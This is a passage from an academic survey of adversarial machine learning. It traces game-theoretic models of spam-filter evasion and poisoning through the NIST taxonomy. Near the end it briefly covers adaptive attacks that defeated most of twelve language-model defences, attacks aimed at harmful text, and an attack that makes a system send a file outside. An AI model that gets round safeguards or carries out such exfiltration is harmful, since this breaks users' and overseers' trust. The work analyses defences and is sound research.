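By 2010 the classification had become more mathematical. Barreno and colleagues start from a threat model, a profile of the attacker's motives and capabilities, and model each class of attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker chooses a procedure for producing the data used to test the classifier. The algorithm trains a classifier on a sample, the attacker's procedure produces the test data in response to that classifier, and both players add up their costs. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure for producing the training data.

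The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has in the game, and the other two axes determine where the defender's losses fall. In an integrity attack, the losses come mainly from malicious instances that get through, and in a targeted attack they come mainly from a few instances. Classifying an attack therefore also assigns the attacker an objective.

This structure resembles the 2004 game, but it has no separate cost for altering an instance. Costs depend on the instance, its true class and the label it receives, so a spammer could value a clumsy advertisement less than a persuasive one but would incur no separate cost for turning one into the other. Barreno and colleagues usually assume, for simplicity, that whatever the defender loses the attacker gains, though they note that their arguments extend to other cost functions. They also let the attacker's procedure use the finished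 classifier, and point out that Dalvi's attacker cannot do this because the defender in that game stays a step ahead.

Barreno and colleagues treat the formal papers mainly as material to classify. They list the good-word and ACRE papers as exploratory attacks, and Dalvi's classifier and Globerson and Roweis's deletion-resistant classifier as defences. They single out Lowd and Meek for giving the attacker a cost for each instance, where other work recorded only whether he succeeded. Barreno and colleagues again appeal to security practice for their assumptions about what the attacker can do, and would rather overestimate him than underestimate him.

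### Capability and knowledge in the 2011 overview

Huang and colleagues added privacy violations as another kind of security violation, in which the attacker uses a system's answers to learn confidential information about its training data. They connected these attacks to research on differential privacy rather than to the spam models. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what published results can reveal about any one person.

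Huang and colleagues also described two ways to limit what an attacker can do to data. In an insertion model, he controls a small number of instances completely. This suits email, because a spammer can write whatever he likes but can send a given user only so many messages. In an alteration model, he can change every instance, but only by a limited amount. This suits a system that monitors the volume of traffic on a network, where each instance covers a period of time and always includes other people's traffic. The alteration model resembles Globerson and Roweis's limit of K deletions per instance, but Huang and colleagues justify it from the network application and do not credit the deletion model.

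They divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the algorithm, the features and the data. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also warn that assuming an attacker who knows everything may make the analysis too pessimistic.

Their network example varies how much the attacker knows. He adds useless traffic while the detector is learning, so that it will later miss a denial-of-service attack. In one case he knows nothing about the traffic, in another he sees the volume at the point where he adds his own, and in a third he knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could know this much, but include the third case to find the limits of the attack. The attacker who saw only his own entry point raised the share of later attacks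 that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28% by increasing average traffic by 10%.

Huang and colleagues draw most clearly on the formal papers when they discuss evasion. They give "cost-based evasion" its own section, and credit Dalvi and colleagues with a defence based on the attacker's costs and Lowd and Meek with the theory of near-optimal evasion by queries. In their view, modelling the cost made explicit what other work had assumed, that an attacker wants the instance that gets through to be useful to him.

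### An attack as an optimisation problem

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of how an attacker could corrupt a classifier's training data, brought the two lines of work together. It cites the deletion model of Globerson and Roweis, the invariance method of Teo and colleagues and the prediction games of Brückner and Scheffer as methods designed for manipulated data. It takes the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks from Barreno and colleagues. Its attacker looks for the training instance that will do the most damage.

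Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, describe an attacker by his goal, his knowledge and his capability, then derive his best strategy from these. If g(x) is the classifier's score and x₀ the instance he starts with, he solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance between two instances and d_max is the largest change he can make. The 2004 spammer solved the reverse problem, in which he minimised the cost subject to getting past the threshold.

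Biggio and colleagues reject that version because an instance that only just passes will fail if the defender lowers the threshold slightly. In the toy filter with a price per character, the 2004 spammer adds "thesis" and "lab", which leaves his advertisement 0.1 below the threshold. If the provider lowers the threshold by 0.15, the filter blocks it. A spammer who minimises the score with a limit of two words adds "thesis" and "meeting" instead. His advertisement is 0.2 below the old threshold, so it still gets through. With a limit of four words, he adds four and ends up 2.2 below the old threshold. The 2013 attacker therefore needs less exact knowledge of the threshold, but he makes more changes than the 2004 attacker would consider worthwhile.

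In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli explicitly connect the optimising attacker to the Berkeley group's earlier taxonomy, which they cite. They express the attacker's goal as an objective function, chosen according to the kind of security violation and how specific the attack is, which are two of the taxonomy's axes. Another axis, influence, becomes part of the attacker's capability, because it concerns whether he can change training data, test data or both.

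### The current NIST taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2 is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to the same subject. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. The OECD's database of AI policies still listed this edition in May 2026.

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They group attacks on predictive systems, which include spam filters, under availability, integrity, privacy and the supply chain. The first three match the security violations in the 2011 overview. Evasion comes under integrity, with a separate entry for evasion of a "black-box" model, whose internal workings the attacker cannot see. Copying a model,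 as Lowd and Meek's attacker did to evade the detector, comes under privacy.

The guide shares this vocabulary with the earlier papers but may not have taken it from them. Availability, integrity and confidentiality were standard headings in computer security long before anyone applied them to spam filters. The distinction between seeing a model and only querying it resembles the difference between the 2004 and 2005 models, but it is also basic to software testing.

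The guide's main criteria omit two parts of the optimising attacker, the cost of a change and the choice of the best move. This makes sense for a guide that has to cover many kinds of attack, because people can agree that an attack violates integrity without agreeing on its cost to the attacker or whether he could have done better. Anyone who wants to calculate how much damage an attacker could do still has to supply both parts.

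### What a common description made possible

Once researchers state an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, they can test several defences against the same attacker, or one defence against attackers of increasing strength. Biggio, Fumera and Roli recommend the second because two classifiers that perform equally well on ordinary data can deteriorate at very different rates as the attack gets stronger.

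The Berkeley group's experiments with SpamBayes, the free filter that Wittel and Wu also attacked, show how an ideal attacker can serve as a reference point. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the user's filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. The most damaging message would contain every possible word, which no spammer could send. Barreno and colleagues simulated this attack anyway and compared it with two practical versions, one using an English dictionary and the other the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussions. They measured how the damage varied with the share of the training mail that the attacker had written. The Usenet list did much more harm than the dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real email.

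The comparison also helps with defences. The group proposed comparing the errors of filters trained with and without each new message, and discarding the messages that did harm. According to Huang and colleagues, this removed every message of this kind, including the ideal ones. When the check was applied to 1,000 untouched training messages, the share of legitimate mail the filter classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam rose from 80% to 87%.

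In the 2010 game, the defender first commits to an algorithm, and the attacker's procedure may then use the classifier that algorithm produces. A test that follows this order therefore has to include an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. Dalvi and colleagues' experiments only partly met this requirement. In repeated play, their simulated spammer adapted to each filter after the defender had used it, but the defender then adapted again, so no adversary-aware filter faced messages designed to get past it.

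Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that adaptive attackers overcame most of the 12 recent language-model defences they examined, most of which had appeared very effective in their original evaluations. Such a test is informative even if the attacker's objective is not realistic in every detail, as long as he tries hard to defeat the specific defence being tested.

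### Attackers who do not fit

According to Barreno and colleagues, known attacks on working spam filters usually disguised suspicious words or added innocent ones. This supports the goal that the evasion models gave to spammers, but the other parts of the optimising-attacker assumption fit real attackers less well.

The formal games keep the features fixed, but a spammer can look for something the filter doesn't measure. If he puts his advertisement in a picture, a filter that reads only text has no suspicious words to weigh. The taxonomy can class this as an exploratory integrity attack, but a calculation based on word costs will not predict it. Barreno and colleagues discuss misspelling as an attack on the features, and mention a defence that compares short sequences of characters, so that an altered word still resembles the original. With that defence, the defender changes the features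 too, so both sides' earlier calculations no longer apply.

Huang and colleagues concede that real attackers also often need only an instance that gets through at an acceptable cost, not the lowest possible cost, and can stop searching once they find one. With hundreds of thousands of word features, even a number of queries proportional to the number of features may be too many. They therefore suggest measuring instead how far an attacker can reduce his cost with a fixed number of queries. A theorem about near-optimal evasion doesn't provide this figure, which matters to a spammer limited to 50 test messages.

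Some attackers have several aims, or use one kind of harm to achieve another. Huang and colleagues give two reasons an attacker might make a filter block legitimate mail. A spammer might hope that the user will switch the filter off and see his advertisements, while a dishonest business owner might want a competitor to lose orders. Both are causative availability attacks, but they are best carried out differently. The spammer succeeds only if the user notices that something is wrong, whereas the business owner does better if nobody notices, so he would block only a few important messages. An objective function that counts blocked messages therefore describes neither attacker well.

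In principle, a modeller could write a suitable objective for each of these attackers, but the defender would have to know which one he faced. Naveiro and colleagues' filter, which averages over many possible attackers, reduces this problem when the defender is uncertain about payoffs and costs. It does not help with a goal or a feature that the defender has not thought of.

### Evidence on the rules of the game

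Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined these assumptions in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. By then, much of the field had moved on to image classifiers, and researchers typically let the attacker make only changes to a given picture that were too small for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues argue that these rules rarely match a specific security problem, and they could not find a convincing example in which an attacker's changes had to be imperceptible. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

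They propose starting with what the attacker needs. Sometimes he must preserve the content of a particular input, as when he uploads a pirated film. In other cases the input only has to carry some payload, and he can build the rest as he likes. Spam belongs in the second group because it has to sell something but does not have to resemble any earlier message.

The spam models of 2004–2011 avoid part of this criticism because their costs represent effort or lost sales, which matter to a spammer, rather than whether someone would notice the change. But most of them still measure these costs from one original message. In the 2004 game, each change to that message adds to the spammer's cost, while a real spammer can write an entirely different pitch that sells just as well. A filter that is hard to evade by altering one message may therefore be much easier to evade if the spammer starts from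 another.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared research with practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. A gradient shows how a model's output would respond to a small change in each feature, and many published attacks use it to find the most effective change. The researchers, some of them from industry, conclude from case studies that attackers on real systems mostly use simpler tactics. In one case, phishing pages that had caused difficulty for a commercial image-based detector used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which take no knowledge of machine learning.

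They also found that a working detector is usually one part of a larger system, which may include fixed rules and human reviewers. An attacker who gets past the classifier may still fail, and one who finds a gap elsewhere has no reason to attack the classifier. In the formal models, the attacker's success depends only on getting the desired label from the classifier.

The case studies can cover only attacks that somebody has noticed, and a careful attacker may be harder to notice than a clumsy one. Attackers also choose their methods in response to the defences they meet. If blurring a logo works, they have no need for anything better, but they might try harder if it stopped working. The case studies are good evidence of what attackers did against those systems, but weaker evidence of what they could do against stronger ones.

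Simple tricks could still fit the optimising attacker if his time is counted, since an hour spent blurring logos may earn more than a month spent modelling the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues would accept part of this argument, because they want researchers to give more attention to attackers' costs. But it makes the assumption less useful for prediction, because almost any behaviour will qualify as optimal if the modeller can add whatever costs make it so. Dalvi and colleagues' defender needs to know exactly which words the spammer will add, and he cannot work that out from the fact that spammers economise on effort.

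### Goals that are hard to write down

Success against a spam filter is easy to define, because the filter either blocks the message or delivers it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models has lost this advantage. One of their examples is an attack that tries to make a model produce harmful text. Whether an answer is harmful depends on its content, on what the user could have found elsewhere and on who is judging. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker can type, since he has no original message to preserve.

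Both the goal and the cost are then uncertain. Researchers can still run an optimising attacker by having a second model score the answers, but the attacker will optimise that score. If the second model scores a useless answer as harmful, the attack will appear to succeed when it has achieved nothing. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could bring little meaningful progress, because progress has been slow even on simpler and better-defined problems.

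For generative models, the latest NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, keeps availability, integrity and privacy, adds "misuse violations", and lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity. For a spam filter, an integrity violation is a wrong label on a malicious instance, and anyone who knows the correct label can count such errors, whereas a generated text has no single correct version to compare it with.

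Some attacks on language models may still be possible to formalise. If an attacker wants a system to send a particular file to an outside address, anyone can check whether it did. The 2004 style of analysis is easier to apply to such a goal, though the attacker's costs and range of possible inputs remain hard to specify.

### When a worst case is enough

Researchers who use an optimising attacker often reply that they are not trying to describe typical behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, assumes that the attacker knows all the training data. This is generally unrealistic, but it shows how much damage an attacker could do in the worst case. A system that can withstand the strongest attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

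The best example of this argument is a result from the Berkeley group's 2006 paper. Barreno and colleagues consider a detector that accepts anything within a fixed radius R of the average of its past data, then adds whatever it accepts to that data. An attacker who wants it to accept a distant instance can move the average towards that instance by submitting others at the nearest edge of the accepted region.

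Suppose the detector starts with N ordinary instances and retrains after every new one. When the attacker adds his first instance, the average moves by at most R/(N + 1). His second moves it by at most R/(N + 2), and so on, because each new instance has to shift a larger collection. To move the average by D radii, he therefore needs at least

N(e^D − 1)

instances. With 1,000 ordinary instances, moving it by half a radius takes at least 649, and moving it by three radii takes at least 19,086.

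The bound comes from finding the best attack, but it applies to every attacker of this detector, because one who puts his instances in the wrong places will need more of them. The bound does not depend on the attacker's motives or cleverness, so evidence that real attackers use simple methods does not count against it.

The difficulty of the attack depends on the detector. As Huang and colleagues point out, a detector that never discards old data adapts more and more slowly to ordinary changes. If it does discard old data, N stops growing and the attacker's task becomes easier. The difficulty also depends on the attacker being limited to influencing the detector through its data, because someone who can change the stored average directly needs no instances.

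A worst-case bound should also reassure a defender only if it covers every evasion acceptable to the attacker. Huang and colleagues write that a high minimum number of queries for near-optimal evasion would be significant evidence of security, but they also observe that real attackers often don't need a near-optimal evasion. When evasions are measured by straight-line distance and there are many features, finding a near-optimal one can take an impossible number of queries, yet multi-line search may still find an acceptable one with few. A successful attack is easier to interpret. If Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds a disguise acceptable to a spammer, the filter is vulnerable, even if no spammer has used the algorithm.

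A defence that relies on the attacker playing optimally may not protect against weaker attackers. Barreno and colleagues noticed in 2010 that Dalvi's classifier can miss unmodified spam that the ordinary filter would have caught, so the optimal attacker is not the most dangerous one for that classifier. Training against the worst feature deletion avoids this problem, because no other permitted deletion can cause the learner a greater loss.

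Barreno and colleagues note that changes which make an algorithm more robust against attack generally make it less effective on average. A provider has to weigh this loss against how likely and how harmful the attack is. The lender studied by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues faced the same trade-off. A worst-case bound contains no information about likelihood, so evidence about real attackers helps in deciding how much protection is worthwhile.

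Barreno and colleagues also describe a defence that needs no model of the attacker's goal. The defender combines the predictions of several classifiers, giving more weight to those that have performed well so far. In certain versions of this repeated game, mathematicians have found ways to set the weights so that the difference between the combined classifier's average loss and that of the best single classifier shrinks towards zero over time. This holds whether the attacker optimises, acts at random or changes strategy every round. But the guarantee is only relative to the classifiers in the collection. If they all read only text and the spammers switch to pictures, the combined classifier will still miss the spam, even though it does about as well as the best of them.
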